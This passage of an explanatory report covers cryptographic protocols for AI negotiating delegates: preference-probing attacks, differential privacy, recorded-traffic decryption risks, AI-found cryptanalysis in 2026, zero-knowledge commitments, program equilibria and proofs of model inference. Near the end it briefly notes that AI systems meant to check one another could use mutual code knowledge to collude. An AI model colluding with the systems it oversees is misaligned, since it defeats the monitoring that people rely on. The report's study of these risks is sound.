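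| 2 | 0, 5, 10 | Z | Y is at most 4 above Z | 161 |
| 3 | 0, 6, 10 | Y (tie) | Y is exactly 4 above Z | 76 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 0 | X | X is above Y | 20 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 0 | Y (tie) | X is at most 2 above Y | 11 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 0 | X | X is exactly 2 above Y | 5 |

The five remaining combinations run from 6, 4, 0 to 10, 8, 4. No further decision can show which one is Ana's, because adding the same number to all her ratings never changes the winner. But Ben's delegate now knows every trade-off she would make among the three plans.

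With these tests, Ben gets 9 + 6 + 1 + 6 + 1 = 23 points from decisions 2 to 6, while honest reports would have brought him 30. A delegate that only wanted plan Z could stop testing after the second decision, because it would already have found a report that gets that plan. The later tests help Ben only if he can use the knowledge elsewhere, for instance when he next bargains with Ana over money.

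The delegates can block this attack by reusing the old answer whenever the same question comes back. If the plans are new each month, the delegates could secret-share a fixed set of weights at the start, such as how much each principal cares about cost and speed, and use the shares to score every plan. Ben's delegate then can't vary its report. But the outcome for each new plan can still reveal something slightly different about Ana's weights, and if Ben's delegate proposes the plans, it can choose them to learn those weights.

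A joint policy's actions reveal part of it, even if the delegates keep the policy itself in shares. When the policy picks Z over Y to save money for next month, Ben's delegate learns one inequality that combines Ana's ratings for both months. This reveals less about this month than a single decision would, but it also reveals something about a choice that hasn't come up yet. The protocol doesn't give a robot's position or actions to the company that rents it out, but anyone who sees the robot go to the same room every morning can guess its task. The policy's choices for situations that never arise stay mostly hidden. A policy covering ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 entries, and a year of monthly decisions uses at most twelve of them.

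### Making the result partly random

Random errors can limit what a result gives away. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition that researchers now use for such a limit, differential privacy. Let *M* be the procedure that turns Ana's report *a* and Ben's report *b* into an outcome. *M* is ε-differentially private for Ana if

Pr[*M*(*a*, *b*) = *o*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*a′*, *b*) = *o*]

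for every outcome *o*, every report *b*, and any two reports *a* and *a′* that Ana's delegate might submit. Whatever Ben sees, it can't shift his odds between two possible sets of ratings by more than a factor of exp(ε). With ε = 0, the factor is 1 and the outcome ignores Ana altogether. (In the usual application, *a* and *a′* are databases that differ in one person's record.) The plain rule "take the plan with the highest sum" fails for every ε, because Y is certain under 392 of Ana's combinations and impossible under the rest.

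With three plans, a simple way to limit what the outcome reveals is for the protocol to output the true winner with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 2) and otherwise pick one of the other two at random.

| Factor exp(ε) | ε | Chance of the right plan | Average total for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 10.67 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 11.00 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 80% | 11.60 |
| 98 | 4.58 | 98% | 11.96 |

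The protocol has to generate the randomness on shares, with both delegates contributing, so that neither knows whether it got the true winner. If Ben's delegate chose the random numbers, it could undo their effect.

At a factor of 8, the delegates pick a worse plan one time in five, and Ben's delegate still learns quite a lot. It gave Y a 29% chance of having the highest total before the decision, and 77% after hearing "Y".

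Repeated decisions weaken privacy much further, because their ε values add up and their factors multiply. The privacy budget is the total ε that the parties are willing to accept. Twelve decisions at a factor of 8 come to 8¹², or about 69 billion, which protects nothing. Keeping the whole year within a factor of 8 would limit each decision to a factor of 1.19, and the delegates would then find the right plan 37% of the time, hardly better than choosing at random. A finer calculation doesn't help with only twelve decisions, but for long series of very noisy ones it lets the total ε grow roughly with the square root of their number, provided the parties accept a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

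Noise works far better with many participants. McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed a rule in 2007 that gives each plan a chance proportional to exp(ε × total/20), where 20 is twice the most that one person's report can change a total. If a thousand principals vote with ε = 1 and one plan leads by 100 points, a tenth of a point per person, that plan is about 148 times as likely to win as the runner-up. With only Ana and Ben, the same rule picks Y 36% of the time. This kind of protection would have been practical for several thousand beet growers, but a pair of delegates probably does better to limit how many questions it decides jointly and who may propose them.

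### Messages that somebody keeps

Ben's side can also keep every message it received, and so can anyone who taps the connection. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a warning by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt once they are able to. This matters more the longer the data stays sensitive. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years and more, whereas hardly anyone needs to hide their shopping for that long. An AI delegate may hold both kinds of data. A psychiatric diagnosis at thirty can still hurt someone at seventy, and a person's genome also concerns their children.

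Some of the messages will never reveal the ratings behind them. The share 52 that Ana's delegate sent for plan X fits every rating from 0 to 10 equally well, so no future computer could work out the rating from it. Larger groups can run whole computations with this kind of secrecy if enough parties stay honest.

In practice the shares travel over the internet under ordinary encryption. When Ana's delegate hid the 8 in the line 8 + 5*x*, it sent 18 to Ben's delegate and 23 to Cleo's. An eavesdropper who recorded both messages and breaks the encryption in 2050 can draw the line through the two points and read off the 8. The delegates could avoid this by handing over memory sticks of random numbers in person and using each number once to mask a message. Secrecy also depends on the other parties staying honest for as long as the shares exist. Two servers whose owners would never collude today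 may have the same owner in twenty years. If any two of three servers can together read everything, at least two must delete their shares to prevent this, and nobody can check that they did.

Ana and Ben alone can't both have lasting secrecy, because a two-party protocol for choosing a plan needs a hardness assumption. In a garbled circuit, the risk is mainly Ana's. Oblivious transfer gave Ben's delegate one of the two labels for each bit of Ben's ratings. If someone later breaks the scrambling function, Ben's side can unmask the other labels in its old records and run the circuit again with any ratings it likes. It could then run the six tests in the table above in a few seconds, without any loss to Ben.

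Ben is better off. In the version of oblivious transfer that Lindell sets out, even unlimited computing power wouldn't show Ana's side which labels his delegate chose. So the principal whose data must stay secret longer should have the delegate that runs the circuit, not the one that builds it. (This works for twelve bits of ratings. The shortcuts that engineers use to produce millions of transfers cheaply give up this protection.)

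### What AI found in 2026

Most of these tools depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and in 2026 AI solved several problems that experts had thought out of reach. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the most famous of these results but perhaps the least dangerous. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above zero.

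The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm has an exponent proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it falls from 1.05 for a thousand variables to 0.84 for a trillion. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he predicts that it will never beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

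Lattice cryptography was hit more directly. In its basic form, the owner of a secret list of numbers publishes many sums of them, each slightly wrong. Nobody knows a fast way to recover the secret from these sums, though school algebra would be enough if they were exact. Structured lattices save space by building the sums from shifted copies of one row of coefficients. Two standards use them, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose both to withstand quantum computers.

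On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that exploits this structure. Its running time grows as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block, which is far slower growth than cryptographers had assumed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The algorithm's advantage appears only as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and add blocks for more security. Anthropic reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

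Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys hastily is more likely to expose data than the attack is. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also sees no imminent danger, but thinks the field will have to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys, because later work often improves an algorithm's constants. Ryan's advice seems sound for a secret that only has to last five years, but Aaronson's worry carries more weight if the secret has to last fifty.

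Homomorphic encryption may be at greater risk than ML-KEM, because CKKS and similar schemes normally use the same kind of structure with *n* in the tens of thousands, and an attack that improves with *n* could be more effective at that size. CIRG's estimate of the computation an attack would need doesn't cover these schemes. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling, and her account of the lattice results matches CIRG's. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

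The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also relevant to lattices. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out how to rewrite a structured lattice problem as a large network of yes-or-no conditions and apply the new method to it. This attack needs no quantum computer, but it would outperform existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

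### The curves in use today

News from early December was more worrying for systems already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred the likely target from a list of methods the NSA wants its operators to track down. The list includes elliptic curves other than two large ones, which points to the common 256-bit curves. Valsorda concludes that these are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. US agencies see no "immediate and widespread" threat, which could mean that few organisations can afford the attack at present. Statements from people who know more have been hard to interpret. Cloudflare's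 chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said he had been briefed, urged everyone not to underestimate the problem. He then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

If Valsorda is right, a negotiation recorded in 2024 could become readable well within its principals' lifetimes. These curves protect most internet connections that don't yet use ML-KEM, and many oblivious transfer designs rely on them. Past signatures and commitments are less exposed, because a forger in 2035 can't change a decision that Ana and Ben carried out in 2026.

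RSA, the oldest public-key method in wide use, has held up better. The NSA still accepts RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Bellovin infers in SMBlog that AI has made no progress on that problem, or perhaps has proved that it is inherently hard. A large quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length.

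The NSA's advice shows how short these lifetimes can be. In 2005 it urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, worried about quantum computers, it told those who hadn't moved not to spend much on doing so. It now accepts RSA for the time being and wants people to stop using the most popular curves. A delegate that followed official advice throughout would have changed methods twice in about twenty years, and anyone who recorded its earlier messages would still have them.

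Hash functions, which turn any data into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse, look safer. NIST's post-quantum standards include a signature scheme built only from hash functions, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect those standards. Delegates can also make commitments from hash functions. But Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that the usual ways of building on such functions can't produce a secure key exchange, and the same limit applies to oblivious transfer. Two delegates therefore need a riskier assumption as well to compute on hidden inputs.

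A protocol can fail even when its hardness assumption holds. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes using AI agents to attack published schemes and confirms failures in eight of them. One was a lattice commitment that its owner could open to any message, which would let a delegate change its report after seeing the other side's. Another was a voting protocol that no longer let a coerced voter hide their vote. In all eight, the underlying hard problem held and the flaw was in the construction built on it. Designers should also be able to use such agents to find flaws before deployment.

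CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods that rest on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Contrary to its earlier advice, the NSA now allows a hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit curve because that is the quickest upgrade available. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another, as the new measure of readiness. Swapping algorithms protects future negotiations, but it can't re-encrypt copies of past ones that an eavesdropper already has.

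The data that goes into the protocol therefore matters as much as the algorithm that protects it. In forty years, few people will care that Ana rated three plans 8, 6 and 2, but some may care about the medical file behind those ratings. A future codebreaker gets only the ratings if her delegate rates the plans locally, but gets the whole file if the delegate sends it encrypted to a model on someone else's server.

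## How zero-knowledge proofs check a claim without showing the evidence

With a zero-knowledge proof, Ana's delegate can show that her bank balance exceeds $10,000 and keep the bank statement on her own machine. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985. A prover (here Ana's delegate) convinces a verifier (Ben's) of a statement, and the proof must have three properties:

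- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Cryptographers test for zero knowledge with a simulator, as they do for MPC. Here the simulator must produce realistic conversations without having seen the evidence.

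### A proof with small numbers

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) builds on a protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1991. The protocol lets someone prove that they know a secret exponent. The table shows the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 23.

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
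| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

After exponent 11 the row repeats, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Calculating a remainder from an exponent is easy. Recovering the exponent from the remainder is called finding a discrete logarithm, and when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

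Suppose Ana's delegate has the secret exponent 7 and has published the remainder 13. It proves that it knows the exponent as follows:

1. It draws a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. Ben's delegate replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 5.
3. Ana's delegate multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number. This gives 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11, and it sends the 6.
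4. Ben's delegate checks that 2⁶ equals 16 × 13⁵. Both leave a remainder of 18, so it accepts.

In general, with secret ρ, random number *r* and challenge β, the answer is γ = *r* + βρ. The check works because *g*^γ = *g*^*r* × (*g*^ρ)^β.

To see why a cheater gets caught, suppose Ben's delegate had sent 6 instead of 5. The right answer would have been 4 + 6 × 7 = 46, or 2 modulo 11. Raising the challenge by one adds the secret to the answer once, so the secret is the difference between the two answers: 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone who could answer both challenges could therefore work out the secret. A cheater who doesn't know it can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems have vastly more than 11.

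A cheater who guesses the challenge correctly can pass the check. If the cheater guesses 5, it can pick 6 as the answer and work backwards to the first message: 2⁶ ÷ 13⁵ = 18 ÷ 4 = 16. That gives 16, 5, 6, the same numbers as in the real conversation. Ben's delegate could have made them up this way without Ana's, so it learns nothing from the conversation. It was convinced only because it received the 16 before it chose the 5, which is why a recording of the conversation wouldn't convince anyone else.

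(This argument assumes that Ben's delegate picks its challenge at random. To stop it from calculating a challenge from the first message, designers can make it fix the challenge in advance.)

AI delegates face a danger here that people don't. If Ben could restore Ana's delegate from a copy saved just after it sent the 16, he could give it a second challenge and calculate the secret from the two answers. So Ana shouldn't let anyone she distrusts run the machine that her delegate uses for proofs.

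### Commitments

Most proofs about private data start with a commitment. A commitment has to be hiding, so nobody can read the value from it, and binding, so its owner can't later claim it held a different value. The simplest kind is a hash of the value together with a long random string. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) explains that this is binding because nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Without the random string, Ben's delegate could hash every rating from 0 to 10 and see which one matched.

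Canetti and colleagues use a different kind of commitment, which works well with Schnorr's protocol. It needs two public numbers, say 2 and 3. Ana's delegate commits to a 0 by publishing a random power of 2, or to a 1 by publishing a random power of 3, with all arithmetic done modulo 23. If it publishes 12, this could be 3⁴ or 2¹⁰, and no amount of computing power would show which one it used.

To open the commitment, the delegate reveals the exponent. It could open the same commitment both ways only if it knew both exponents, and from those it could calculate which power of 2 equals 3. Finding that power is a discrete logarithm problem, which the delegate can't solve when the numbers are large. Neither side may choose the two public numbers, because a delegate that built the second as a known power of the first could open every commitment either way. A public source of randomness can supply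 them.

Ana's delegate can also prove that a commitment holds a 1 without opening it, by using Schnorr's protocol to show that it knows the exponent for 3. Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Berry Schoenmakers extended this in 1994 to either-or statements. To show that at least one of two commitments holds a 1 without revealing which, the delegate runs Schnorr's protocol on both at once and fakes one proof by choosing its challenge beforehand, say 9. Ben's delegate then sends a single challenge, say 5, and the challenges used in the two proofs must add up to it modulo 11. The other challenge therefore has to be 7, which Ana's delegate couldn't have foreseen, so that proof is genuine. Ben's delegate can't tell which proof is fake.

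Proofs like these can cover any calculation. The prover commits to every intermediate bit and shows that each one follows from the bits before it.

### Proofs without questions

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way for the prover to calculate the challenge itself instead of receiving it from the verifier. The challenge is a hash of the prover's first message and the statement it is proving. In *Speranza* (2023), a system for signing software, the hash covers the commitments and the prover's first messages. If Ana's delegate changes its first message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too. The delegate could keep trying new first messages until one happened to suit its challenge, so there must be far too many possible challenges for this to be practical.

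The proof is now a single message that anyone can check at any time, so Ben's delegate can forward it to Cleo. If Ana doesn't want Cleo to know what is in her account, her delegate can instead prove the statement "Either Ana's balance exceeds $10,000, or I know Ben's secret key." This convinces Ben's side, which knows that nobody else has the key, but it doesn't convince Cleo, because Ben's delegate could have produced the same proof itself.

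Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren showed in 1994 that a one-message proof with nothing arranged beforehand can be fully zero-knowledge only for statements the verifier could check unaided. Practical systems therefore rely on a hash function or a shared random string. Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* reports a new result that narrows the gap between zero-knowledge proofs and ordinary written ones.

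### Budgets, bounds and credentials

Suppose Ana's budget is $11 and she offers $9. To prove that the budget covers the offer, her delegate commits to each of the four binary digits of 11, which are 1011. In binary, 9 is 1001. A four-digit binary number is at least 1001 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other three is 1. So her delegate proves that the first commitment holds a 1 and that at least one of the other three does too. Ben's delegate learns only that the budget is at least $9.

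A similar comparison shows that a number isn't too large. The MPC protocols for choosing a plan assume ratings from 0 to 10, but Ben's delegate could secret-share a 50 for plan Z. To prevent this, the delegates can require a proof that each rating is within bounds. They must also check that the rating in the proof is the one that enters the computation. Otherwise, Ben's delegate could prove that a 9 is within bounds and then share the 50. *Speranza* uses the kind of check they need, a proof that two commitments hold the same value. These checks don't stop Ben's delegate from reporting 0, 0 and 10, which are all within bounds.

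Credentials connect a hidden number to somebody who can vouch for it. Ana's bank signs a record containing her balance, the date and her public key. Her delegate then proves that it knows a recent record with a valid signature from the bank and a balance above $10,000, and that it holds the matching secret key. Checking a signature is a calculation like any other, so the proof can include it. Ben's delegate sees neither the balance nor the signature. If the signature were visible, two counterparts could compare the signatures they received and recognise the same customer.

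Ana herself can be the issuer. If she signs a spending limit, her delegate can prove that an offer is within its authority without revealing the limit. American Express's *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to check what an AI agent is allowed to do or has done.

But even a correct proof about a bank balance can mislead. Ana could use the same $10,000 to reassure five counterparts at once, and because the proofs hide her identity, they might never find out. Her delegate could also prove that she has the money without mentioning a loan for twice as much. Ben's delegate has to ask for the right statement, such as a signed record of both her assets and debts, or ask that money be set aside for this deal alone.

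More fundamentally, a proof can't guarantee that the committed data is true. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) describes a market in which households trade electricity. Its proofs show that each payment matches committed energy quantities and published prices, without revealing a household's data. If the operator's records don't match a commitment, the household can show that something is wrong, but not which figure reflects the electricity delivered. Somebody has to trust a meter for that, just as they have to trust a bank for a balance or a doctor for a diagnosis.

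### Selling at a hidden price

Canetti and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the rules of a deal rather than its inputs. A seller normally commits to a mechanism by publishing it, but this can reveal trade secrets. For example, a buyer who knows how the seller estimates demand could work backwards from the best price to the seller's costs.

The poet Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret price for one of his poems. His publisher was to name a bid, and the lawyer would then compare the two. But the lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that.

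Cryptography can replace the lawyer. Suppose Ana is selling Ben a used book. Prices can range from $0 to $15, and she has settled on $11.

1. Ana's delegate commits to the digits 1, 0, 1 and 1. Using the small numbers from before, it might calculate 3⁴, 2⁷, 3⁹ and 3², and send 12, 13, 18 and 9.
2. Ben's delegate says that the book is worth $8 to him.
3. The price is higher, so there is no sale. Ana's delegate proves that the hidden price is at least $9, just as it proved that a budget of $11 covered an offer of $9. Ben never learns the price.

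If Ben's delegate had said $13, Ana's would have revealed the price and the four exponents. Ben's delegate would have checked them against the commitments, and Ben would have bought the book for $11.

In a one-off sale, Ben's delegate does best by telling the truth, because the price is already fixed and its report only decides whether Ben buys. But the protocol hides Ana's rule and not Ben's report, so Ana's side learns that the book is worth $8 to him and could offer it to him tomorrow at a new price of $8. An earlier version of the paper combined the protocol with methods that also hide the reports, but those methods give the players more moves during the protocol and so more ways to behave strategically.

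In this example, Ben has a reason to be honest whatever the price. Other rules need a proof that honesty is best before anyone reports a value. Suppose Ana sells the book in two halves, each a 50% chance of getting it, at hidden prices *s*₁ and *s*₂. Her program buys each half for Ben only if half his reported value covers its price, and it never buys the second without the first. If *s*₁ is $6, *s*₂ is $2 and Ben values the book at $10, he gets nothing by telling the truth, because $5 is less than $6. If he claims $12, he gets the book for $8. Canetti and colleagues show that honesty is always best exactly when *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂, so Ana's delegate proves at the start that the two hidden prices meet this condition.

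### What hiding and committing require

Publishing the rule would satisfy only Ben, and saying nothing about it would satisfy only Ana. Canetti and colleagues define what each side should get. Let *M* be the hidden mechanism, *t* the reports and *x* the outcome that Ana's delegate announces.

The protocol is committing if, whatever Ana's delegate does, there is some mechanism *M* with the promised properties, settled before the reports, for which

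Pr[all checks pass and *x* ≠ *M*(*t*)] ≤ ε.

It is hiding if Ben's side can't tell apart any two mechanisms *M*₁ and *M*₂ that both have the promised properties and give the same outcome for *t*. For every program that Ben's side might use to guess which of them ran,

|Pr[guess is *M*₁ when *M*₁ ran] − Pr[guess is *M*₁ when *M*₂ ran]| ≤ ε.

Ben's side must also be unable to tell them apart before anyone reports. Both definitions cap the cheater's computing power at *B*. An honest seller must always pass the checks, and honest parties must need little extra computing, even when *B* is enormous and ε is tiny.

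Their main theorem is that protocols meeting all four requirements exist for any mechanism and any number of players, as long as somebody can write down a reasonably short proof of the promised properties. The seller first sends one message containing a commitment to the mechanism's full description and a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism has those properties. After the players send their reports, the seller sends the outcome and a proof that the committed mechanism produces it. The players send only their reports, as they would if the mechanism were public.

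The theorem holds if any one of four hardness assumptions is true. One is the assumption behind RSA, and another is that learning with errors, the problem behind lattice cryptography, is hard. The other two involve variants of the discrete logarithm problem, one of them combined with a problem about noisy bits.

In the general protocol, both hiding and committing depend on the assumption, so someone who breaks it in 2050 might be able to read an old mechanism from the recorded messages. In the book sale, only committing depends on it, because the commitments and proofs fit equally well with every price consistent with the outcome. Even unlimited computing power would never reveal Ana's $11. But if the delegates use one of the elliptic curves that may already be weak, Ana's delegate might be able to change its price after hearing Ben's report.

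### Binding a delegate to a secret bargaining rule

Suppose Ana's delegate plans to ask for a deal worth 8 points to her, come down gradually, and refuse anything below 6. If it publishes this rule, Ben's delegate can offer exactly 6, as the counterparty in Liu's test did once it knew the limit. If it simply keeps the rule private, Ben's delegate may suspect that Ana's is making up its limits as it goes along.

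Ana's delegate can commit to a rule before the talks begin without revealing it, then prove after each reply that the reply followed the rule. It can also prove certain facts about the rule in advance, such as that it accepts any offer worth at least 8 to Ana, or that it treats every counterpart alike. Ben then knows that Ana's side isn't adjusting its terms to what it has learned about him.

Ana gains less bargaining power from a secret rule than from a public ultimatum. A threat to walk away influences Ben only if he knows it is real, so her delegate eventually has to prove that it will accept nothing below her limit, which reveals the limit. Ben's delegate can also learn the rule gradually from her delegate's responses, as it learned Ana's ratings by varying its own reports.

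The proofs expose a breach but don't prevent one. Ana's delegate can stop responding to avoid an outcome its rule would produce, and only a deposit or a contract would make that costly. Canetti and colleagues also exclude promises that nobody can state precisely, such as keeping to the spirit of a law. Their protocol doesn't help Ben choose between two sellers with hidden rules, because he could know that both are honest and still not know which is cheaper.

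### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a more open way for programs to trust each other, in which each reads the other's code. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains the idea with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players can each take $1 or give the other $3. Each player gets $1 more by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with $1 each instead of $3.

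Now suppose that each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. Ana submits "give if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise take". If Ben submits the same program, both get $3. If he submits anything else, Ana's program takes the dollar, and Ben gets at most $1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that program equilibria can reach any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves.

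Oesterheld points out that the identity check is fragile, since an extra space in Ben's copy would end the cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because no sound proof of a false statement exists.

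Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but with a high enough length limit they cooperate. The reason is a result in logic, Löb's theorem: if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove that much just from reading the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. (The limit on length makes the full argument harder.)

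Language models can already work with such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about these programs.

But reading a delegate's code may expose everything it knows about its principal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that reveal private information only to counterparts whose programs will do the same and keep to an agreed plan. They prove that players using such programs can reach, in equilibrium, every efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off than under the others' harshest punishment. This avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining because players in this model can withhold their information but can't falsify it.

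In one example, a country could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. A zero-knowledge proof could prove the army's strength without revealing the weak point, if both sides trusted whoever signed the data.

### Proving facts about code instead of showing it

If a counterpart needs the answer to only one precise question about committed code, it can check a proof instead of reading the code. The earlier version of *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* included a method for players in games with several moves to commit to hidden strategies and prove only certain properties of them. Other researchers do the same for software. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) describes how the owner of a private program first builds an ordinary proof that the program is correct,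 then convinces a verifier that such a proof exists. The paper's own system, Crêpe, proves that two text-search patterns match exactly the same texts, even if the patterns look different. An identity check that worked this way would not fail because of Ben's extra space, although such patterns are far simpler than a bargaining program. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) splits the task of verifying a system into separate conditions and proves in zero knowledge that a secret certificate meets each of them.

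In the game with the dollars, the delegates could proceed in this way:

1. Ana's delegate commits to a program and proves that it gives Ben the $3 exactly when it receives a valid proof that Ben's committed program will give.
2. Ben's delegate commits to a program that gives Ana the $3, and proves that it does.
3. Both programs run, and each side gets $3.

If Ben's delegate did anything else at step 2, Ben would get at most $1. Neither side has seen the other's code, and the programs needn't match. Löb's theorem is unnecessary because the delegates take turns.

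Partial knowledge of this kind may be enough for a good deal of cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model programs that have only a belief about which program they face. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. The paper warns that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same knowledge to collude.

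A reader of the code can also notice things nobody thought to ask about. A proof that Ben's program will give Ana $3 doesn't show whether the program also stores everything her program sends. Ben's delegate could prove that it doesn't, but only if Ana's delegate thinks to ask and can state the question exactly.

With both reading and proving, Ben still has to show that this program is the one that governs his side's behaviour, which is another weakness, and one that DiGiovanni and Clifton raise about shared code. For a payment, the delegates can set up the account so that it pays out only with a valid proof that the committed program ordered the payment. Ben's work on plan Y has no similar safeguard, so he could run a second program that Ana has never heard of.

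Zero-knowledge proofs work best for short rules, such as a price, a limit or a voting procedure. Many delegates will instead decide by running a large language model. Even proving that the model produced a particular answer takes a lot of computation, and hardly anyone can prove how it would behave in every negotiation.

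## Proving what a counterpart's AI model computed

When a language model makes Ben's decisions, the rule Ana would like to check consists of the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Ben may have told her which model he uses, perhaps one that an independent tester has found to bargain honestly. But her delegate sees only the text it receives, which could also have come from a cheaper model or one trained to bluff.

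A proof can rule out such a switch. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a prover of that name and writes the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

Here *W* is the model's weights, which the prover has committed to, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the reply. The seed *r* determines the model's random choices between likely tokens. Ana's delegate contributes a random number to the seed, so Ben's delegate can't pick a seed that produces a convenient reply. The claim also includes the rule for when the model stops. Without it, the prover could present the opening words of a reply as the whole reply, for example by cutting "I accept if you pay for delivery" to "I accept".

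### Turning a model into checkable arithmetic

To commit to billions of weights, provers such as Sable use a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the weights in small groups, then hashes the hashes in groups, and so on until only a few are left. Changing any weight changes the final hashes. The prover can later open one small group by revealing it along with the few hashes that connect it to the top. (Sable first adds redundancy to the weights, so that a prover who tampers with them has to change a large share of the tree.)

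The next step is to make the arithmetic exact. Chips normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the machine adds from the left, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A difference like this can change one token, and therefore every token after it.

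Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding in advance. The numbers it multiplies lie between −127 and 127. All the checks work modulo a prime of about 2 billion, so Solberg also had to prove that the quantities being compared always stay below the prime. Otherwise a cheater could shift a result by a multiple of the prime and still pass.

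The whole-number version differs slightly from the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions' most likely next tokens match at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions score 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Ben's delegate has to use the whole-number version to negotiate. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if a provider runs the original model and tries to prove the reply afterwards, the two versions may produce different tokens, leaving even an honest provider without a proof.

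### Checking a sum without repeating it

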